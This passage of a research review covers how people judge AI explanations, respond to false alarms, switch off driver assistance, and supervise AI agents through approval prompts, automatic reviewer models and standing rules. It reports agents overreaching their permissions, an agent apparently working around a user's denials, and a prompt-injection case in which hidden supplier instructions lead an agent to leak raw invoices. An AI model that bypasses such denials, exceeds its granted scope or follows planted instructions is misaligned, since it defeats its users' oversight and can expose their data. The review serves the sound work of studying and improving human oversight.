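Even an explanation that is easy to check may cover only part of a decision. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an AI. In some groups, the AI listed what it had detected, such as the total value of the player's cards. Some players could also correct these details and watch the advice change. The study used two versions of the AI, which were about 99% and 81% accurate in testing.

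The explanations made players agree with the AI more, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Players could easily compare the list with the cards in front of them, but this showed only whether the AI had read the cards correctly. They still needed to know the best move for that hand, which the list did not explain, so the result may not contradict the argument about verification. Only 23 of the 52 players who had controls for correcting the AI used them. With 104 people in eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

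### Arguments for and against a decision

Another approach is to give people reasons both to accept the decision and to doubt it. In the exam experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 57.3% of answers overall, so the counterarguments did not simply make people more suspicious of everything. The groups were small, so the result is promising but not yet established.

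People who thought they might solve a problem with more time seemed to benefit most. Their judgements were correct 64% of the time with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone. They may have known enough to recognize which side had the better case.

The quality of the counterarguments matters too. In one example, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone *might* make, such as forgetting to divide by two, but identified no actual mistake. A person who can't do the calculation can't tell such a warning from a real objection. For the same reason, adding "This could be a false alarm" to every blocked email would not help users decide which ones to release.

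A useful counterargument would be specific to the block in question. Beside the reason for the block, the assistant could show that the address is new but belongs to the same firm, or that the user has sent the same attachment there before, and let the user weigh those facts. No experiment described here tested this approach with interventions.

### Explanations that respond to trust

People who trust an AI too much need a different explanation from those who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that adapted its explanations to the user's level of trust. One group answered school science questions, and the other, made up of doctors, diagnosed invented patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned who was right,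 and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected how they responded when it disagreed with them. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

The assistant therefore gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In the most successful condition, inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice) fell by 38%. Decision accuracy rose by up to 20%. Making people pause also reduced overreliance, but it did not help those who trusted the AI too little. The researchers found similar results with a real language model in place of the simulated assistant.

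The assistant had no information about which recommendations were right, so it gave arguments for even bad advice when trust was low and against even good advice when trust was high. This approach can still help on average if most people with low trust are rejecting advice from a system that is usually right. The simulated assistants were right 71% or 64% of the time, and a less accurate system might only reduce justified distrust.

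Using trust as a guide is also difficult in practice. The researchers could not estimate it well enough from behaviour alone, so they relied on participants to report it after every problem. They also told participants the correct answer each time, so participants could adjust their trust to the AI's record. Someone whose email filter stops a message often never finds out whether the stop was necessary, so their level of trust would be a worse guide to what they need.

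### What the better results depend on

Explanations help most when people can easily compare them with something they can see or already know. The maze highlights met both conditions, being checkable and easy to check. The five bars explaining decisions about job applicants could be checked against the CVs, but doing so takes about as long as judging the CV directly. Medical reasoning can be as hard to assess as the case itself, which may be why it swayed students away from the right drug after they had initially chosen it.

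To help people spot wrong decisions, explanations for them must also differ noticeably from explanations for right ones. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study of 68 people checking facts with an AI, correct reasoning increased trust, which suggests that people noticed some differences in quality. But expressions of certainty increased trust too. If a system sounds equally sure of every decision, its certainty doesn't help people spot the wrong ones, and it would mislead them if the system sounded sure only when it was wrong.

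Forming a judgement first may help people rely on their own knowledge. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026). Spillner and colleagues found the opposite with student records, so the benefit isn't reliable. It may depend on whether people's first answers are good. The email user has committed to sending the note, but probably without considering whether the address was genuine.

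Practice alone does not seem to be enough. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 British adults 15 skin images, each with an AI's cancer prediction, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants' case-by-case ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 images, but they did not know the correct diagnoses, which limited what practice could teach them. The study also compared five introductions to the system, and only one reliably affected how closely the ratings tracked the AI's performance. That introduction showed how slightly blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction.

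Explanations are more likely to inflate trust than to help people spot errors when people can't judge the decision themselves, the explanation is fluent, and it reads the same whether the system is right or wrong. Many chatbot refusals meet these conditions. A user told that a request "could enable cyber harm" can agree or disagree, but can't check which part of the request caused concern or whether the system misread it.

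## How repeated false alarms change people's response

Most experiments on AI advice end within an hour or so. Someone who uses a safety filter for months also learns from its track record, which can look very poor even when the filter is worth having.

### A filter that is usually wrong and still useful

Suppose people ask an assistant to carry out 10,000 actions, 20 of which would do harm. A filter catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of the rest:

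| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 19 | about 100 | about 119 |
| Allowed | 1 | about 9,880 | about 9,881 |

Only 19 of the 119 stops, or 16%, are justified. The filter is unlikely to stop any given harmless action, but there are 499 harmless actions for every harmful one, so false alarms far outnumber justified stops. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that warnings are often mostly false even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. The share of justified stops depends heavily on how common the danger is. If 200 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, 66% of the same filter's stops would be justified.

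A user who requests ten actions a day would see a stop about every eight days and a justified one about every seven and a half weeks. The chance that the first five stops would all be mistakes is 42%. A user who concludes that most stops are mistakes would be right, but switching the filter off would let through all 20 harmful actions instead of one.

Keeping the filter prevents 19 harms but causes about 100 needless stops, so it is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than about five times as bad as a needless stop. A stolen bank balance is easily that bad, but a rude word in an email may not be. The developer could also set a stricter threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more harm. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) notes that designers have no guidance on which balance users want, beyond an assumption that both kinds of error matter equally.

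### Ignoring the alarm

In the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then called the shocks off. The volunteers reacted with less fear to the next threat. Researchers call this loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

People don't usually stop responding altogether. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The other 10% answered either all alarms or none. Matching leads to avoidable mistakes when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. Ignoring them all is still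 a bad policy if a missed danger is much worse than a needless response.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. The participants ordered supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. In the first experiment, 56 students had to decide whether to act on each alarm without being able to check it. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group.

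When only 10% of alarms were true, students responded to about 16% of alarms by the second half of the session. Individual students used different strategies, so this average doesn't show that each one matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Those who ignored alarms weren't necessarily careless, because the scoring penalized a missed fault and a needless response equally, and ignoring alarms left more time for the supply orders.

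The second experiment let 80 students check each alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98%. When Manzey and colleagues made a check take about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. But the fourth experiment showed that the benefit depended on how much other work people had to do.

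Students checked more often than their pay justified. In the group with 10% true alarms, checking an alarm earned an average of 0.4 points more than ignoring it, but took time worth roughly 1.2 points on the supply task. This is hard to reconcile with the maze experiments, where people seemed to check only when it was worth the effort. Students who know that an experiment is about alarms may be unusually conscientious, and few email users would keep checking this often for a year.

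### Doubting the silence

When a filter allows an action, that also suggests the action is safe. A user can therefore lose trust in the filter's decisions to block actions, its decisions to allow them, or both. Alarm researchers call responding to alarms "compliance" and use "reliance" only for trusting that no alarm means no danger.

In principle, false alarms should affect only how people respond to alarms, and missed dangers should affect only how much they trust that no alarm means no danger. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) with 32 students who steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read, so looking at it made their steering worse. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and two had alarms that were wrong on 32 of 80 trials. The researchers told students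 with a faulty alarm which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Time to respond to a real failure when the alarm sounded | d' for detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm. They also responded more slowly, probably because they were double-checking the gauge. An alarm that missed failures did not slow people's response when it did sound.

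The false alarms also seemed to make students trust the alarm less when it was silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even on trials with no alarm and no failure, they steered significantly worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss, and so come to see the whole system as unreliable. Each group had only about eight students, though, and 32 false alarms in 80 trials is a high rate.

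Other evidence conflicts with this. In the chemical plant study, the students who had the most false alarms could also rely most on silence to mean that nothing was wrong. When they were able to check whether the silence was correct, they did so less than any other group. In a driving experiment, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002) found that missing alarms reduced trust more than false ones did. False alarms fairly reliably weaken people's response to alarms, but it is unclear whether they also make people trust silence less.

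Someone who ignores the email filter's stops loses the benefit of the 19 correct ones. If they also doubt the filter when it allows an action, they may start checking the 9,881 actions it allowed, only one of which is harmful.

### False alarms with a visible cause

A false alarm does less damage when people can see what set it off. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) tested 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator. Three of the four groups had a collision alarm. Every driver encountered 12 harmless events, such as an oversized vehicle drifting briefly into their lane, and five real dangers.

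The accurate system sounded only for the five dangers. The other two sounded 17 times each, so 29% of their alarms were justified. One gave its 12 unneeded alarms during the harmless events, when drivers could see a possible reason, and the other gave them at apparently random moments.

| | Accurate | Unneeded but understandable alarms | Random false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
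| Braked after an unneeded alarm | – | 82% | 35% |

Both faulty systems had the same success rate, yet drivers trusted the understandable one much more. When a danger developed slowly enough to watch, drivers with the understandable system braked more often than any other group despite its earlier mistakes, while drivers who had heard random alarms slowed less and swerved more than those with an accurate system. In a sudden emergency at the end, the groups did not differ significantly.

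However, the understandable alarms also led drivers to brake for the harmless events more often than drivers without an alarm did, and needless braking can cause a collision on a busy road. Seeing the trigger kept drivers responsive but did not help them recognize that the alarm was unneeded, so part of what Lees and Lee measured may be inflated trust. The system also did not explain its alarms, and drivers found the reason on the road, where they could check it.

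### Drivers who switch assistance off

People can also avoid unwanted interventions by turning the system off. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) surveyed almost 13,500 members of European motoring clubs. About 31% said they switched off lane keeping, which steers the car back when it drifts, compared with 13% for adaptive cruise control.

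Other surveys have produced very different rates. In January 2025, the British consumer organization Which? asked 1,561 car owners whether they switched systems off at least some of the time. Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle* gives results from another British survey on whether people had switched them off. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 German truck drivers, and Trans.info has more figures from that survey.

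| Survey | Lane keeping | Speed assistance | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Brake | 10.3% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| German truck drivers | 56% | 16% | 5% |

Differences in wording and vehicles may explain some of the variation between the surveys, but they seem unlikely to explain a sixfold gap between two British surveys in how many drivers switched off emergency braking. The ranking of systems was more consistent than the rates. In all three surveys, drivers were least likely to switch off emergency braking, which is also the system that should intervene least often.

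Half of the people who turned off lane keeping told Which? that they found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. One driver, aged 75, said the car corrected the steering when she crossed the centre line to get past parked cars. Some Austrian drivers in VOL.AT's *ÖAMTC Analysis* objected that the system intervened when they had deliberately not signalled. Drivers like these seem to know what triggers the system, and to switch it off because they know it will keep treating intended manoeuvres as drift.

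The official accuracy figure for speed assistance can hide the errors that drivers notice. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that EU approval requires a car to recognize the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, instead scored three cars each time the limit changed. The worst was right over 91% of the distance but at only 74% of the changes, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*. A long stretch of motorway with one limit raises the distance score, even if the driver gets a wrong warning at about one in four new signs.

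Mistakes aren't the only reason people turn warnings off. Most people who disabled speed assistance told Which? that they felt they didn't need it, and even an accurate beep can irritate a driver who is speeding on purpose. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) has better evidence than a survey, because researchers checked the settings of nearly 2,400 American cars brought in for servicing. Visual speed warnings were on in 71% of cars that had them, but audible warnings were on in only 14%.

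### Insulin pumps that hand back control

People with type 1 diabetes live with automated interventions day and night. The Medtronic 670G, which American regulators approved in 2016, was the first commercial pump to adjust background insulin automatically using readings from a glucose sensor. Users still had to enter what they ate and calibrate the sensor with finger-prick blood tests.

The pump left its automatic mode when it could no longer rely on its readings or its own control of the user's blood sugar. A missed calibration or several hours at the highest permitted insulin dose could trigger an exit. The user then had to find the cause and restore automatic mode. The right response depended on the cause, because a finger-prick test fixes a missed calibration but not a blocked insulin tube.

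In a 2019 study, Rayhan Lal and colleagues followed 79 users aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months, and 33% were not using it at a year. Of the 26 people who had stopped at a year, 16 cited sensor problems and three cited fear of low blood sugar. The rest mentioned supplies, sports or a preference for injections. People who used automatic mode more tended to have better blood sugar control, although those who managed their diabetes well may also have found the mode easier to keep running.

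Laurel Messer and colleagues reported similar results in 2020 for 92 young people, 28 of whom gave up automatic mode within six months. These 28 complained most about calibrations, the number of alarms and the time it took to make the system work. Young people who started with higher blood sugar were more likely to stop, although they had the most to gain. High blood sugar can itself force the pump out of automatic mode, so they may have had more interruptions.

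Both studies recorded why people stopped using automatic mode, but not whether they could tell why the pump had exited it on a given occasion. A user who blames "the sensor" may be right, or may give that explanation for every exit. Better understanding might have helped some people prevent exits, but it wouldn't have removed the finger-prick tests or stopped alarms from waking people.

### Explanations and disuse

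The best evidence that explanations might slow disuse is indirect. Drivers kept responding to false alarms whose cause they could see, and the chemical plant students stopped ignoring alarms once they could check them. MdynamiX found that Danish drivers trusted driver assistance more than other Europeans did and switched lane keeping off less. It also found that their motoring club actively tells members about these systems. But Denmark also has good roads, a different mix of cars and drivers who are more open to technology, and the survey can't separate these influences.

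Training may matter too. About 32% of the German truck drivers had received no instruction in their assistance systems, and Trans.info reports that lack of training is a main reason drivers switch them off. A briefing could teach drivers why lane keeping nudges a truck on a narrow road, but it could equally confirm to them that the nudges won't stop.

Chatbot users were more satisfied when they got a reason for a refusal if refusals were rare, but not significantly more satisfied if refusals were frequent. Explanations also take time to read. In the filter example, a user who reads the reason for every stop will read about 100 justifications for mistaken stops and 19 for correct ones. People who must approve an agent's actions face a similar burden.

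Design changes have a better record. The share of American cars with lane systems switched on rose from 51% to 87% in eight years, according to IIHS. Over that period, carmakers replaced many of the beeps with less annoying vibrations and moved some off switches from a button into a menu. Neither change required drivers to understand the system better. Because the menus made some systems harder to turn off, not all of the increase reflects greater acceptance.

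None of these studies gave explanations to a randomly chosen half of users and then recorded who switched the system off over several months. Even if such an experiment clearly showed that explanations led more users to keep the system on, the explanations might not have helped them. If a harmful action is only twice as bad as a needless stop, users are right to switch the example filter off, and an explanation that persuades them to keep it on leaves them worse off.

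## How non-experts supervise AI agents that ask, pause or are blocked

A software agent that edits files, sends messages and spends money may need permission dozens of times a day. Each time, a person or a program has to decide whether the agent can go ahead. Developers mostly use one of three designs for this, which differ in what the user learns when an action doesn't happen.

### Three ways to decide what an agent may do

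In the simplest design, the user approves each action:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as deleting a file.
2. The program that runs the agent holds the action back and shows the user a description of it or the raw command.
3. The user allows or denies it.
4. After a denial, the agent carries on with the task and may look for another way to do the same thing.

Automatic review puts a second AI model in the user's place:

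1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The reviewing model compares it with what the user asked for and with a list of dangerous kinds of action.
3. The reviewing model lets the action run, blocks it or, in some versions, passes it to the user.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user.

With standing rules, the user decides in advance:

1. Before the agent starts, the user picks "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as spending money.
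2. A program works out which kind each of the agent's actions belongs to.
3. "Allow" lets the action run, "never" blocks it, and "ask" brings up a prompt.

| What stopped the action | What the user typically sees |
|---|---|
| The user's own denial | The prompt, then a message that the agent skipped the action or tried something else |
| A reviewing model | Often only the agent's next step, unless the agent asks for help |
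| A "never" rule | A label marking the action as blocked |

People who deny an action themselves know what stopped it. When a "never" rule stops an action, the cause should be almost as easy to identify because the user wrote the rule, but users forget their rules, and tools can be sorted into the wrong category. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their likely consequences. In a test with many deliberately difficult tools, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A user whose agent was wrongly stopped would look for the cause in a rule that had nothing to do with the action.

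Users can't always choose the design they want. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that offered little transparency or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for permission every time an action needed it, and users couldn't grant it in advance. Its agent mode controls a remote web browser, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser.

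### Where the reason for a block goes

Under automatic review, the reason for a block goes to the agent first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the reviewing model blocks an action by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, it sends the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The program calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A session could therefore have 19 blocks, with no three in a row, before the program calls in the user, although the agent may ask for help sooner.

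OpenAI uses a similar process for its coding agent, Codex. In 2026, it published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route without asking the user. After the other three, it stopped to ask.

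According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a command in Codex opens a list of up to ten recent denials, and the user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The automatic reviewer then examines the action again, with the user's approval as added context, and can still deny it. A user whose approved action is denied again might reasonably suspect a fault.

When the agent does mention a block, the user reads the agent's version of the reviewer's reason. The reviewer's stated reason may already differ from the actual cause, and the agent's version can add further errors. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't read the agent's messages, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic describes no similar safeguard for what the agent later tells the user.

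No published experiment seems to have asked lay users why an agent was blocked. The nearest evidence comes from *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), which studied people who had never used an AI agent before. Some misunderstood when and why they had to take over from the agent. Users can at least see when an agent hands back control, but they get less information about a block that the agent works around.

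### A simulated day with an overeager assistant

Yan compared the three designs with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox in the morning to finishing travel plans in the evening. The participant had asked for eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as trying to buy a lounge pass, read private messages and post publicly about the trip.

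All three groups saw the same action descriptions. For automatic review, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and passing ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants with standing rules set one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
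|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of each action, and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all requested actions went ahead under every design.

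The rules left most decisions to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

It is unclear why these participants approved so much more than the others. People who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category, so those who did see prompts may have been more lenient. But that can't explain the whole difference. When the assistant wanted to buy the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 participants got a prompt and 19 approved. Counting the other four as refusals still gives 54% approval, compared with 32% among people asked to approve each action. The number of prompts doesn't explain the difference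 either, since the automatic review group saw about as many. Perhaps participants took a prompt as a sign that the action had already passed their rules, but Yan did not ask them for their reasons.

Approving overreach isn't necessarily a mistake. In the group that approved each action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, and many people would welcome that call even though they hadn't asked for it. Yan therefore asked participants beforehand which kinds of action they would want. People in the standing rules group later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said an assistant should never take on its own initiative, and they approved 24 (43%). Some may have changed their minds when they saw a specific case, but the approval rate suggests that a general preference gives weak protection once people see a plausible request.

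For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every case of overreach without stopping anything the participant had requested. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, though they couldn't have known what would happen that day. In the other three categories, "never" would also have blocked useful actions, so "ask" was an understandable choice.

The simulation may not predict how people behave with a real agent, because participants had no money or messages at stake and finished in about 11 minutes on average. Yan also added people to the standing rules group after random assignment had ended, but this doesn't seem to have produced the result, because the gaps were larger (25 and 19 points) in the original sample. A more important limit is that the automatic reviewer never blocked anything. It passed every case of overreach to a person, so the results don't show how people respond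 to the silent blocks in commercial products.

Participants rated how clearly they understood what each decision allowed or denied and how in control they felt. These ratings did not differ reliably between the designs, and even the group that let most overreach through felt in control. Participants did not have to say what had stopped a particular action.

### Approving out of habit

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts. Programmers who use agents all day answer far more and approve nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate in Claude Code at 93%. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%, but reported that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

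Neither number proves that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands are safe, approving 97% is about right. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so rejections are weak evidence of how carefully they look for danger.

In the same article, Anthropic describes an experiment that gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

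The testers were professionals, but they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Each also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands the researchers had chosen to be obvious.

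The experiment doesn't show how well automatic review avoids false alarms, because the article doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the same test. In March, Anthropic reported that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The company said then that switching to automatic review was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, but its later experiment suggests that such people are rare.

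Programmers also write much looser rules than Yan's participants, who chose "allow" for just 7% of their rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that allowed some commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic, nearly all of those users had at least one rule so broad that the agent could run almost anything. A rule that allows Python, for example, lets the agent run programs that delete files or send them elsewhere. The two groups were different people doing different work, but "ask" is also much less of a burden in an 11-minute session than over a year. Lay users might also choose "allow" more often if they used an agent daily.

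*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users approved actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both problems). Uninformative prompts typically showed a command without its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how often approval leads to damage.

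In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, not just in Claude Code. If other companies do the same, lay users will answer fewer prompts and have more actions blocked by a model they may not know about.

### What a prompt needs to show

Besides fatigue, people may approve a dangerous action because the prompt leaves out the fact that makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from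 this request that the agent is about to break the instruction.

The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first kind of prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added details such as the exact file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them to show their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices. It did not indicate whether the action broke the user's instruction.

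| Prompt | Approved safe requests | Approved unsafe requests | d' | Understood the request | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Combined effect | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The d' column, calculated from the approval rates, rises with each step. Participants who saw more evidence became somewhat more cautious but also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. These prompts worked better than most explanations of AI advice have, probably because they gave people facts to compare with an instruction instead of arguing for a decision.

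Most of the improvement came from showing the evidence at all. The groups were too small for Hossain and colleagues to establish that the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals further than the log did. The statements in the prompts were always accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch a wrong one.

Better prompts take longer to read. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes on them each day if they showed the combined effect instead of the short description. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to spend that time. With a real agent, nearly every request may be harmless, and users may soon skim the longer prompt too.

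In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned record of its steps. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old record were.

### How well practitioners know their own agents

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a later survey of another sample of 115. These people understand software, but most did not build the agents they use. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agent behaved and 24.3% said they partly did. Almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding.

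The gap doesn't directly measure overconfidence, because survey respondents picked an answer from a list while interviewees had to talk about what their agent did. People often rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something, as the studies of zippers and loan predictions found. One experienced interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Most respondents (62.6%) reported doubts about whether agents really did what they claimed, so at least 36% must have had such doubts while claiming full understanding. Someone can understand how an agent works in general and still doubt one of its reports, but the overlap suggests that "full understanding" meant something fairly modest to many respondents.

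About 48% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers suggest that actual attention may be lower.

One interviewee, while debugging with Codex, refused several of its requests for permission. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have, or it may have switched to a harmless method that needed no permission, but the interviewee couldn't tell which.

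Salerno and colleagues trace this to an ambiguity in the word "deny". A user who presses "deny" when an agent asks to open a password file may be refusing access to that file only, or may mean that the agent should not do anything that requires the password. An agent that then finds another route to the password has complied with the first meaning but not the second, and the user sees the same thing on the screen in both cases.

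Agents can also surprise people in the opposite way, by doing more than they were asked. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. No rule stopped it, because its permission covered the whole workspace.

Non-programmers probably find an agent's behaviour even harder to follow. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users, who mostly found the records of an agent's steps illegible. One user without a technical background said, "I basically trust it".

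### Silent errors and visible failures

If users can't follow what an agent does, they have to judge it by the finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent error in two, and failed visibly in two.

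Participants had to run a set of automatic checks and get a pass before finishing a task. Code with a silent error still passed. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. When code failed visibly, it also failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

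Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors (27.8%) in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the next three. Their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed an error. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent errors they failed to fix.

Most of them had tried to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the attempts broke down:

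| Stage | Number of the 71 silent-error tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other means, such as reading the code directly. The largest drop-off was between checking anything at all and checking something relevant. Asking the agent to "check the code" or rerunning the supplied example felt like supervision but could not reveal the missing refunds. In five tasks, participants saw evidence of the error but misread it.

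Visible failures are easier to deal with, partly because the task design kept participants from moving on until the checks passed, and the comment told them where to look. Seeing a failure may also have made people more careful briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop is suggestive at best.

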